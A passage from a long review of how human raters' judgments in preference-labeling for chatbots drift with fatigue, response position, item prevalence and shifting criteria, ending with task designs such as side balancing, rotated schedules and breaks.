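Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. In the morning, the hit rate is 80 percent and the false-alarm rate is 10 percent, so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. Changing only the threshold does not change d′.

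A manager who tested this rater only with faulty responses would see the same 60 percent detection rate in both evening rows. But a rater who can no longer tell good from bad needs a rest, while one who has become reluctant to flag anything may just need a reminder of the standard. The method also fails if false alarms are very rare at the start, because they can't fall much further and a higher threshold then looks the same as a loss of discrimination.

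Recent experiments add a third cause, *lapses*, in which a person misses even an obvious signal because her attention is elsewhere. Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, compared the first and last four minutes of an online vigilance task. They found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a higher threshold and only weak evidence of worse discrimination. All three changes appeared in a similar experiment with 99 young adults. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* reanalyzes data from 553 people on a different task and favors threshold changes and lapses as explanations. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports changes in threshold, lapses and guessing, but not in discrimination.

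The higher threshold may have a cause other than ordinary tiredness. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* discusses the view that people lose motivation and say "yes" less often to avoid mistakes.

For a rater who flags faults, a higher threshold means more leniency, so these experiments are consistent with the falling rate of hate-speech flags among Beck and colleagues' annotators. In a forced choice between two responses, a general change of threshold cancels out, but lapses still affect the labels. A watcher who lapses says nothing, but a labeler still has to choose, and she will do so at random or pick her usual side. Across many pairs, this would look like a fall in discrimination even if she judged well whenever she was paying attention.

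However, watching a screen for rare signals is a poor model of reading. The signals are brief, and people can't go back to one they missed, whereas a labeler can usually reread an answer. Judging numbers or other symbols is closer to labeling, and performance has declined less consistently in experiments that use them than in those that use simple sights and sounds.

### When bad responses become rare

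A rater's threshold can also change because the mix of items changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began calling dots blue that they had earlier said were not. Participants who saw a steady share of blue dots didn't change how they judged them.

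The effect still appeared when the team told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and even when the team asked and paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

In the experiment closest to labeling, which used text, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. After 96 proposals, the team made unethical ones rarer for some participants. Because most of what they were reading was acceptable, these participants became harsher and rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

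This suggests that raters might start to flag milder faults as a chatbot improves. Suppose 100 responses from an old version include 30 bad ones and 20 borderline ones, and raters flag all the bad ones and 5 of the borderline ones. In 100 responses from a new version, only 10 are bad and 20 are borderline. If raters kept the same standard, the number of flags would fall from 35 to 15. If they now flag 12 of the borderline responses, it falls only to 22, and the count misses more than a third of the improvement. Raters could also begin to choose between two responses based on a borderline fault that only one of them has.

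However, other experiments have found the opposite. In a simulated baggage check, people missed far more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one dropped from 50 to 2 percent. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the difference depended on whether people were told if they were right. They had people judge 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, and cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent after the first 200 in each set. Among the 51 people analyzed, the blue category widened without feedback and narrowed with it. Discrimination stayed about the same in both conditions, so the change was in the threshold for calling a dot blue.

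Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can keep track of. A person who gets no feedback may notice that she is saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more. If she does get feedback, she learns that most of her mistakes are now false alarms and becomes more cautious.

On this account, raters who never hear whether their flags were right would become harsher as bad responses grew scarce, while those who got an immediate correction after each item would become more lenient. Corrections during training might also have a lasting effect. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had done the feedback condition first did not widen the category once the feedback stopped. But participants in these two experiments read no text and saw each item for half a second. A preference project also rarely has a correct answer to reveal for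 every pair.

### Drifting towards harshness

The ethics-board participants became harsher because the mix of proposals changed, but people can also judge less favorably because they are paying less attention. Belton and Sugden gave people three patterned mugs and three luxury chocolate bars, one at a time, and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one back. The prices fell over the six items, most sharply after the first. Belton and Sugden suggest that as the novelty wears off, people pay less attention to the item they would be giving up and notice fewer of its attractions.

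Bing's judges drifted the other way, giving higher scores as a session went on. Declining attention could explain both results if less attentive raters drift towards the verdict that takes less work. An owner has to notice a mug's good points to price it highly, whereas a judge often has to notice a web page's faults to mark it down. If so, raters told to start from full marks and deduct for errors would become more lenient, and raters who have to justify every point they award would become harsher. None of the studies discussed here has tested this.

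The best-known claim that tired people become harsher comes from *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor started at about 65 percent, fell almost to zero by the end of a session, and returned to about 65 percent after the break. The paper suggests that judges who have made many decisions in a row fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is.

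An effect this large should arouse suspicion, and critics soon found that the cases weren't heard in random order. *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last, who were less likely to win parole. If 60 percent of prisoners with lawyers succeeded and 10 percent of the others did, the success rate would drop by 50 percentage points over a session even if the judges never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

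Glöckner (2016) noted in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* that favorable rulings took longer than refusals. A judge who can roughly predict how long a case will take will put off the long ones when lunch is ten minutes away, so the last cases before a break will mostly be quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce much of the decline in favorable rulings before breaks, so the original study probably overstated any effect of fatigue or hunger.

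Labelers who can skip tasks or choose among them may plan in the same way. Someone with ten minutes left in her shift will take a pair of short answers over two long essays, so her last labels will come from easier or different material. An analyst who compares these with her morning labels could find drift in either direction, even if the labeler's standard has not changed.

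## What preference data on language-model responses shows

Public preference datasets show which side raters choose more often, and a few include repeated items that show whether raters make the same choice twice. The datasets contain almost no information about how a rater's choices change during a session.

### The second response wins slightly more often

Wang and colleagues found the slight preference for the second response after combining the labels for each pair. The second response won 41.6 percent of tasks, the first won 36.5 percent, and the remaining 22 percent averaged out to no preference. With about 9,100 tasks, the 5.1-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

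Majority voting makes a lean towards the second response look larger than it is in any single rater. Suppose three raters judge two equally good responses, and each has a 52.2 percent chance of picking the second. The majority then picks it 53.3 percent of the time, which matches the second response's share of the tasks that had a winner. On these assumptions, a single rater's position term is only about 0.09. That is between the values for Bing's experienced judges and its novices, although both groups leaned towards the left, not towards what they read last. The real term may be larger, because many pairs in the set are not evenly matched, and a small bias rarely changes the winner when one response is clearly better.

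The lean was strongest in close calls.

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Won as "slightly better" | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| Won by a larger margin | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Had the higher helpfulness score | 33.9% | 39.3% |

Second responses had a quarter more narrow wins than first responses, but only 6 percent more clear wins. Raters would produce this pattern if they chose the response they read last whenever they could hardly tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues also suggest that stronger models wrote more of the second responses, but this explanation fits less well because better responses should increase clear wins at least as much as narrow ones.

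However, raters gave the second response the higher helpfulness score more often, by 5.4 points, and a tie-breaking habit in the final choice could not have affected scores they had already given. Better second responses could explain the gap, as could a recency effect that improves a rater's impression of the second response as she reads it. An analyst who knew which model wrote each response could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the same two models in both orders.

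The successor to this dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has 40,476 pairs covering general questions, science, code and several languages. It reports low position bias in each of these groups, on the grounds that the average preference is close to zero relative to its standard deviation. This test is lenient because the standard deviation mostly reflects how much the pairs differ in quality. In the earlier dataset, the average was 0.065, less than 4 percent of the standard deviation of 1.72, yet annotators preferred the second response noticeably more often. Comparing the average with its standard error is a better way to tell whether a lean is real. The standard error in the earlier dataset was about 0.018, which puts the average 3.6 standard errors from zero. The newer paper also reports a slight lean, about as large as before, and gives the same two possible causes.

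### Swapping the sides

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, ruled out one of those causes by showing each of 30 language models equally often as the first and second response, so stronger models could not appear more often in one position. The study covered ten Indian languages. Workers for the data company Karya read a question and two answers on a smartphone, chose one answer or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Three workers judged each of 21,690 pairs, and the majority decided. The team found no particular preference for either position.

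Watts and colleagues took 10 percent of the original pairs, nearly 2,000 in all, and added a copy of each with the answers swapped. On average, the verdicts on the copy and the original matched more than 90 percent of the time. They conclude that position bias was very low.

Consistency of 90 percent still allows a 10-point gap between the win rates of first and second answers. If the better answer wins in both orders for 90 percent of pairs, and whichever answer comes second wins the other 10 percent, then second answers win 55 percent of the time and first answers 45 percent. This gap is about twice the one in Wang and colleagues' data, so the two results don't conflict. The actual bias was probably smaller, since people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to position.

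Workers may have been more consistent because they came to know the answers and remembered which ones they liked. The team used only 20 questions per language and compared every model with every other, so with 14 models each answer appeared in at least 13 pairs. It is also unclear whether the same workers judged both copies of a pair. New workers would probably have matched the original verdicts less often, because the three workers on a pair agreed only moderately (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

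Each judgment took about five minutes, so a hundred pairs would take more than eight hours, long enough for fatigue to matter. But the consistency figure pools all the judgments, so it doesn't show whether workers became more sensitive to position late in the day.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined 27,734 pairs from three public datasets and found that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50 percent of the time. This figure doesn't measure position bias in people, because the researchers randomly reordered the responses after people had voted. If voters had picked the second response in 60 of 100 pairs, the reordering would put about 30 of those 60 winners in second place, along with about 20 of the other 40, for a total of about 50. The result would be about 50 percent however biased the voters were.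 The researchers reordered the responses to test language models as judges, and the models were given the new order.

### Scores before choices

Wang and colleagues' data also bears on whether raters anchor their choices on the scores they have just given. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the overall preference. On the five-point scale, the scores differed by one point in 58 percent of slight preferences and by three or four points in 93 percent of strong ones. But raters did more than convert scores into choices, since the raters as a group still preferred one response 45.5 percent of the time when both had the same helpfulness score.

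A rater with a firm opinion would give matching scores and choices even if neither influenced the other, so the correlation doesn't establish anchoring. A project could test for anchoring by having half its raters choose before scoring. If scores anchor choices, the two should match more closely among raters who score first, though choices could also anchor scores.

Wang and colleagues suspect that people judge responses differently when rating them one at a time than when comparing them, because the two tasks create different expectations. In their early experiments, reward models trained on preferences inferred from score differences performed comparatively poorly.

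### The same choice three days later

The most direct test of whether people repeat their own preferences is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like chatbot answers that use stored information about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

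| First choice | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These are true repeats of real preference choices, so they are more relevant here than most of the evidence on self-consistency, but there are only 75 of them. Even if all 75 were independent, the overall rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 57 to 79 percent, and the uncertainty is greater because ten people each made several of the choices. Strong preferences seem more stable than slight ones, as one would expect, but with samples this small, the 15-point difference could easily be chance.

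The repeat rate expected by chance is below 50 percent, because the form allowed ties and a tie on the second occasion counts as a failure to repeat. In the main study, participants called 18 percent of pairs "about the same". Someone who gave that many ties and otherwise chose at random would repeat an earlier preference 41 percent of the time. So even slight preferences probably contain some information.

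It is tempting to take the 32 percent of choices that people didn't repeat as a sign that something about the raters had changed. But a rater who never changes can produce the same figure. Suppose she has an 80 percent chance of choosing response A every time she sees a pair, which is a gap of about 1.4 in the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that she makes the same choice twice is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

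A rater who is certain about 36 percent of pairs and picks at random for the rest would also repeat 68 percent of her choices, even though neither rater is tired or has changed her standard.

The study is also poorly suited to detecting fatigue, because the whole task took roughly half an hour and participants had little time to tire on either day. They were judging answers to their own questions, and a person's needs can change in three days. For each person, the researchers chose the 15 pairs with the largest relevant differences out of 100 candidates, so people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

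Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their reward models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better". This makes the test less noisy, but it excludes close comparisons, where position and tiredness can most easily change which response people choose.

### Why similar prompts are not repeats

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports some larger figures from two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were and did not judge responses. Neither analysis covers choices between two responses.

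PRISM used a language model to find pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning that the same person had responded to, and counted a pair as a conflict if that person's scores differed by at least 15 points. The median rater had conflicts in 56.4 percent of their pairs, but only 136 of all 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were conflicts.

Both numbers can be right if a few people supplied most of the pairs. Suppose nine raters each have two pairs, one of them conflicting, and a tenth has 40 pairs, two of them conflicting. The median rater then has a conflict rate of 50 percent, but only 11 of the 58 pairs conflict, or 19 percent. When a typical rater has only a few pairs, her rate is a very rough estimate.

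The reported average difference of 23.7 points over all 683 pairs is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If four fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the conflicting fifth would have to differ by more than 58 points on average. Yet the average was 35 in the 44 conflicting pairs that the team examined most closely.

The larger problem is that most of the conflicts are not true repeats. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the responses were identical in only 65. In the other 71, the rater was scoring a different answer, so a different score may have been correct. If one model replies to "Hello" with a friendly greeting and another with an error message, a consistent rater will score them perhaps 80 points apart.

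Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the set further to 44 pairs with the same prompt, response and model. For example, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The 44 cases do not show how often raters contradicted themselves, because the team started from pairs that conflicted, which left out any repeats that raters scored consistently.

The team attributed 25 of the 44 conflicts to raters having no real preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, 4 to confusion or careless reading, and 1 to a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers based these judgments mainly on the content, assuming, for example, that nobody has a stable preference about a routine greeting. A rater who has stopped paying attention might also move the slider carelessly on a greeting, so the count of 4 could understate inattention. The team replies that conflicts persisted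 among people who passed attention checks, but a person can pass an occasional check and still stop paying attention between checks.

Even a real change in scores need not change a preference label, because a rater's general strictness cancels out when she compares two responses.

### The 18.6 percent figure

The other much-quoted result comes from PluriHarms, in which Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of related prompts that the same people had rated, with 100 raters in total. In three of the pairs, the prompts asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. This shows that wording can affect ratings, but it doesn't test whether a person's ratings change over time.

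When the team then removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other raters.

Some of the changed verdicts would have changed anyway, because removing raters at random also changes close majorities. The difference in averages may partly come from the scale. A rater who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 has a high average and cannot have large conflicts, while one who uses the middle of the scale has a lower average and more room to contradict herself. Consistency and average score would then be linked even if consistency had no effect on how harmful people found the prompts.

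The comparison is between different people, not between early and late ratings by the same person, so it cannot show that the lenient, inconsistent raters were tired, even though flags become rarer as annotators work. A project also could not screen out unreliable raters in advance, because demographic, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in the team's model.

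### When "better" changes its meaning

A rater can also contradict herself because she changes her mind about what matters. One PRISM participant scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that she saw the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Both views are reasonable, and the instructions did not specify which to apply.

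The word "helpful" is also open to interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. An annotator who sticks to one meaning will be very consistent, even if the developer meant something else. A new annotator may start without a settled meaning and form one while labeling. After thirty pairs in which the longer answer buried the solution, she may decide that "helpful" means getting to the point, and her later choices will differ from her earlier ones.

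An annotator whose criterion changed would seem to have poor self-consistency even if her later labels were better, as with Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators. Evidence from preference data is weaker, because two scores from one person don't show when her criterion changed or whether the change lasted.

Hidden repeats could distinguish a new criterion from fatigue. A labeler might see some pairs twice in the first hour, some twice in the fourth, and some once in each. If she has settled on a new criterion, her choices will match within each hour but less often between the two. If she is tired and choosing at random more often, her choices will match least within the fourth hour. If she falls back on an easy rule, such as always picking the longer answer, her fourth-hour choices may match very well, and the result would look the same as a new criterion.

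Raters' reasons would help in that last case. Wang and colleagues collected written reasons, and Watts and colleagues collected spoken ones. An analyst who also had the order of the labels could check whether a rater's reasons shift from "the second answer gets the date wrong" to "the first answer is nicely organized" as the hours pass.

### No measurements within a session

Published analyses of drift within a preference-labeling session are hard to find, and none of the works discussed here contains one. Some of the necessary data is public, however. LMSYS (2023), the group that started Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 votes from April to June 2023 with an anonymous code for each user and the time of each vote, so anyone can put a user's votes in order.

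Most of the sessions are too short to show how votes change over a long session. Arena (2024) reports around 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in the site's first three months, or fewer than three votes per address. Some enthusiasts must have voted far more often, but they wrote their own prompts and could leave at any time. A visitor who starts with questions about tax law and ends by asking for limericks will vote differently at the end even if she isn't tired.

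LMArena (2025) later released 140,000 conversations from April 17 to July 25, 2025, with an analysis of how the data changed over those months. The analysis compares the data before and after the site launched a new interface on May 27. It covers changes in the site and its users, but it would not show how one person changes during a session. The dataset could support an analysis of single sessions if it links each person's votes and gives their order.

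Long labeling sessions take place in paid projects, but the public datasets from these projects usually lack records of breaks and time on task, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the same person seldom rates the same output twice in widely used datasets.

The image-labeling data behind *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* are an example of what a suitable release could look like. Each person also answered 10 attention checks, and the files preserve the order of the answers and the response times. People were right 94.9 percent of the time on average. One person started out well, but their accuracy collapsed partway through and they failed four of the checks. Their good start is visible only in the ordered records.

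A within-rater regression on time in the session would fill the gap for preference labels. It would estimate whether each rater's choices come to depend less on the difference in quality, and more on position, length or formatting, as the session goes on. Each rater would need to see the pairs in a separate random order, so that late pairs are no harder than early ones. The estimate of quality should come from other people who saw the same pair at different points in their sessions, because a rater's late choices can't be judged against themselves. The records would also have to include breaks, since a rater who has just returned from one may behave more like one who has just started.

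Such a study need not be huge. Suppose raters choose the better response 69 percent of the time in the first half hour of a four-hour session and 65 percent in the last, a fall in discrimination of nearly a quarter. If the labels were independent, a study would need about 2,200 from each half hour to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance threshold. At 40 seconds a pair, about 50 raters could supply them in one session each. Scale AI's raters gave Wang and colleagues more than 25,000 labels, so the logs of one ordinary project could be enough if they record the order of the labels and enough of the raters worked for four hours.

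## Task designs that reduce order and fatigue effects

Hiding other people's votes removes the bandwagon effect. Swapping the responses' sides of the screen leaves each rater's position bias in place but ensures that it helps each response equally often. Many designs spread an effect evenly in this way without removing it, which is often enough for a fair comparison between two models. They don't reduce fatigue, since shuffling a queue doesn't make raters more alert.

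Thomas and colleagues recommend several of the designs below at the end of their account of Bing's labels. They did not test these designs, and they ask anyone who adopts one to measure whether it works. There are still few trials to draw on.

### Both sides of the screen

Thomas and colleagues advise showing each system on the left and on the right equally often in side-by-side comparisons. This takes almost no extra effort, and the argument for it is based more on arithmetic than on experiments.

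Suppose one rater labels each of 200 pairs, and the new model's response is on the left in 100 of them. The comparison between the two models is then fair, but each label is still biased towards one side. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so a project that trains one has to balance every pair by assigning it an even number of raters and showing each arrangement to half of them.

The software also should not assign sides by a separate coin toss for each label. With four raters per pair, there is a one in eight chance that all four see the new model on the same side, so about 25 of the 200 pairs would have no balance.

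When models aren't balanced across positions, a lean towards one side is hard to interpret. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human choices between chatbot responses in seven languages, with separate judgments of relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. When annotators had a preference, they chose the response labeled A 58 to 64 percent of the time on every criterion except safety. As with the lean in Wang and colleagues' data, the cause could be position bias or stronger models supplying response A more often.

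### A different queue for each rater

Giving each rater a separate random order prevents the shared errors that arose in Mathur and colleagues' translation task, where every worker saw the items in the same order. None of the studies discussed here has compared separate and shared orders for preference labels.

Giving each rater a different order may reduce agreement between raters, because some of that agreement came from seeing the items in the same order. A manager who judges label quality by agreement could then conclude that the labels had become worse.

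Random queues can also place a pair in the same half of the session for every rater. With four raters, the chance of this is one in eight, so it will happen to about 25 of 200 pairs.

The time of day and the day of the week can also affect labels. Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing the work for all systems simultaneously and, where possible, always at the same time of day and week. This means waiting until the slowest model has produced its responses. A rater judges both responses in a direct comparison within the same minute, so the advice matters more when a project compares model A with a reference in March and model C with the same reference in April. Thomas and colleagues also suggest repeating some items across batches to measure how much timing changes the labels.

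### Mixing prompts or keeping them together

Thomas and colleagues recommend mixing queries within a session. They argue that if neighboring documents clearly differ, a judge compares them with each other less and comes closer to an absolute judgment.

Mixing queries within a session would prevent runs like the one in Scholer, Kelly and colleagues' experiment, where twenty documents of equal quality on one topic shifted grades. But it doesn't remove every sequence effect. Bing's judges worked on mixed queries, and their labels still matched the session's first label more often than chance for about ten items.

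Grouping comparisons that share a prompt saves time when the prompt is long. Suppose a project compares four responses to one prompt in all six pairings. A rater needs two minutes to understand the prompt and look up the facts, then one minute for each comparison. The six comparisons take 8 minutes if the rater does them together, but 18 minutes if the project spreads them over a week and the rater has to start over each time.

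The rater will probably also be more consistent if she judges the six pairs together, as TREC assessors seem to have been with near-copies they saw close together. But if she gets a date wrong in the first comparison, she will carry the error into the other five, so her judgments will be consistent but share the same mistake.

A reasonable compromise is to keep each prompt's pairs together but shuffle the prompts, and the pairs within each prompt, separately for every rater. Each rater then looks up the facts for each prompt only once, and different raters start from different comparisons.

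### Practice items can become anchors

Raters' first judgments help them form a standard, so many projects have them start with practice items that don't count. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators completed five training examples, and the annotation lead checked that they had understood the task before letting them start.

Studies of working raters suggest that practice might help. The previous score had less and less influence on the better workers in Mathur's study as a batch went on, and the first label's apparent influence at Bing faded after about ten labels. If the first label really acts as an anchor, a project could discard the first ten labels of each session, but this would achieve little if a judge's standard just wanders throughout the session.

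Practice items can also create the effect they are meant to prevent. If all five examples show an excellent response beating a decent one, raters may start work with a demanding standard, as did the assessors who first saw twenty good documents. Because every rater would have the same standard, agreement would be high, and hiring more raters would not correct the shift. Qarout and colleagues' suggestion to start with documents already known to be relevant carries this risk if those documents are all good.

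A practice set should therefore cover the whole range of pairs, including those where both responses are poor and those where the two are nearly equal. A project team can also check whether the examples anchor later labels by giving two random groups of raters different practice sets and comparing their labels on the same later pairs. This is a smaller version of Scholer, Kelly and colleagues' experiment, and the only extra work is writing a second set.

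### Choices, scores and ties

Asking raters to choose between two responses, instead of scoring each one, removes their general leniency from the label. But a choice doesn't show whether the preferred response is good, so a developer who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice still needs ratings or flags, even though these drift.

Forced choices also cause problems when annotators see no difference between two responses. Mikhailov and colleagues allowed ties, which made up 13.8 percent of labels for overall quality, 72.4 percent for truthfulness and 94.6 percent for safety. If annotators had been required to pick a winner on safety, about 19 in 20 labels would have come from annotators who saw no difference, and many of those labels could have reflected habits such as picking the left side.

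A tired rater can use a tie button to avoid choosing. Leaving the button off, as Wang and colleagues did, seems defensible when raters judge overall quality, where true ties are fairly rare. For a narrow criterion, leaving it off would mostly add noise.

### A schedule for 200 pairs and four raters

Suppose a project compares a new model with an old one on 200 prompts, and each of four raters judges all 200 pairs. At 40 seconds a pair, each rater works for about two and a quarter hours. The project randomly divides the pairs into four blocks of 50, called P, Q, R and S, and rotates their order so that each block falls in a different quarter of the session for each rater.

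| Rater | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | S | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P | S |
| 3 | R | S | Q | P |
| 4 | S | P | R | Q |

Every block appears once in each quarter of the session, so every pair receives one label from each quarter. Each block comes directly after every other block exactly once. Within a block, each rater gets the 50 pairs in her own random order.

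To balance the sides on which responses appear, the project splits each block into halves of 25 pairs. In one half, the new model's response is on the left in quarters 1 and 4 and on the right in quarters 2 and 3. In the other half, the sides are reversed. For example, rater 1 sees a pair from the first half of block P in quarter 1, with the new model's response on the left. Raters 4 and 2 see the same pair in quarters 2 and 3, respectively, with that response on the right, and rater 3 sees it in quarter 4 with the response on the left. The new model's response therefore appears on each side once early and once late.

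Neither model now has an advantage in side, stage or rater, so these don't distort the comparison between them. The comparison between stages is also fair, because all four quarters contain the same 200 pairs and the same four people, and in each quarter the new model is on the left for 100 labels and on the right for 100. If raters discriminate less in quarter 4 than in quarter 1, harder pairs can't be the reason. An analyst can also check whether the left side wins more often late in the session, which the simple model predicts for tired raters.

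The schedule shows only the net effect of practice and fatigue, since both grow from quarter to quarter. If everyone starts at nine, time of day also changes along with time on task, and only staggered starting times would separate their effects. The schedule is also a poor way to measure change in individual raters. Rater 1 sees block P first and block R last, so if R is harder, she will seem to have got worse.

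In the simple model, the rotation spreads the effect of falling discrimination evenly across pairs. Suppose the true gap is 0.8 for every pair, the position term is 0.2, and the raters' discrimination falls from 1 in quarter 1 to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in the next three. If all raters took the blocks in the same order, with balanced sides, the fitted gap would be about 0.79 for pairs in the first block and 0.40 for pairs in the last. With the rotation, it is about 0.61 for every pair.

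The rotation spreads the tired judgments evenly across the pairs, so the pairs are now comparable. Their gaps are still a quarter too small because the rotation doesn't improve any of those judgments.

Long tasks need a different schedule. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators averaged 12 minutes per item, and at that pace 200 pairs would take each rater 40 hours. The quarters would be spread over a working week, and each would include both mornings when raters are fresh and afternoons when they are tired. The project would have to rotate blocks within each day instead.

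### Caps and breaks

To raise the quality of late labels, a project has to change the raters' working conditions. Thomas and colleagues suggest it may be worth capping the number of documents a judge labels in one session or one day, but neither they nor the studies in the earlier sections give a number. Answers held up well across 30 choices between presidential candidates, while one person's work in the image-labeling study deteriorated sharply after about 120 images. A single cap would stop some people while they were still doing good work and come too late for others.

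Shorter sessions also increase the share of labels given near the start of a session. If the first ten labels of every session are biased towards the first label, that bias affects 5 percent of labels when a rater judges 200 pairs in one session and 20 percent when she judges them in four sessions of 50. A cap on session length lowers her earnings, too, unless the project finds her other paid work, and she may make up the difference on another platform and return no less tired.

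Breaks within a session avoid some of these drawbacks. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested very short breaks in a randomized trial. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were given at least an hour's worth of one of three tasks. Some occasionally got a comic to read, others got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds, and a third group got no breaks. Each combination of task and break condition had 30 workers, for a total of 270, and the researchers kept pay equal.

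The team mainly measured how long people kept working. The table shows the team's regression coefficients converted into work done relative to the group without breaks, assuming the regression's outcome variable was the number of completed tasks.

| Task | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 3.0 times as much (p = 0.002) | 4.6 times (p < 0.001) |
| Merging database entries | 1.3 times (p = 0.45) | 2.8 times (p = 0.006) |
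| Identifying the subject of an image | 0.5 times (p = 0.04) | 1.5 times (p = 0.29) |

Breaks helped most on the task that required the most reading, which is also the task most similar to preference labeling. Rzeszotarski and colleagues think that breaks put people off the image task because it was so quick and easy that a game was only a distraction. The evidence that breaks put people off is weak, because only the game had a significant negative effect, and that effect would not be significant after correcting for six tests.

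The trial provides much weaker evidence about label quality. Accuracy on gold items and working time improved slightly, but neither change was significant, and groups of 30 are too small to detect a modest gain. By the same conversion, workers without breaks rated only about five articles on average, so most of them probably quit out of boredom long before they were exhausted.

Retention may be the wrong goal for a labeling project. If a rater stays for a third hour because of a comic break, the project gets more labels from when fatigue is most likely. A better trial would fix the number of pairs, assign breaks at random, and compare how well raters discriminate between responses in the last half hour.

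### Time limits and pay

A time limit would prevent fatigue only if it led raters to work fewer hours. Time limits are usually meant to save money, so the main question is how much they reduce quality.

Rahbariasl's 2018 University of Waterloo thesis, *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, tested limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds per document, after which the document disappeared from the screen. Participants judged either full documents or paragraph-long excerpts that an algorithm had picked as most relevant, which made six conditions of 20 documents each. A six-by-six Latin square, a rotation like the one in the schedule above, set the order of the conditions.

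Participants judged faster under tighter time limits, with no significant difference in quality. They judged at least as well from excerpts as from full documents, and better in most cases, in much less time.

This is encouraging for search judging but carries over poorly to chatbot responses. An assessor can call a document relevant after finding one good passage, while a preference labeler may have to find one false sentence anywhere in a long answer. An excerpt chosen for relevance may leave that sentence out, and a rater with 15 seconds may never reach it. The sessions were also short, with 120 documents taking at most 70 minutes.

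A time limit based on the average working time is especially harmful for long responses. If working times are spread evenly around an average of 12 minutes, a 12-minute limit cuts off half the tasks, including most of those that needed careful checking. A generous limit still ends tasks when people have walked away from the screen, but gives others time to look things up.

Hourly pay removes the financial incentive to rush. Mikhailov and colleagues paid $25 an hour on average, and Bing also paid its judges by the hour. But the Bing judges' scores still rose during a session, so hourly pay does not prevent drift. None of the studies discussed here assigned preference raters to different forms of pay, so the benefit for label quality is plausible but unmeasured.

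### Splitting a hard judgment into checks

A tired rater who only has to pick the better response can skip the fact-checking without anyone noticing. Skipping it is harder if the rater has to judge separately which response is more accurate, which follows the instructions better and which is better written. Separate judgments also reveal trade-offs. In 10.2 percent of Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, the annotator preferred one response on one specific criterion and the other response on another. A rater who has stopped weighing accuracy can distort the labels most on these pairs.

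*Break It Down* (2015) tested splitting arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks into small independent parts. The work took longer overall, but the results were better, and people may have coped better with interruptions. These tasks have correct answers and divide cleanly, whereas a few separate checks don't fully capture an overall preference.

*Annotation Sensitivity*, cited earlier on survey shortcuts, also reports an experiment closer to labeling. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a form for flagging hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and reported the share of tweets flagged under each version.

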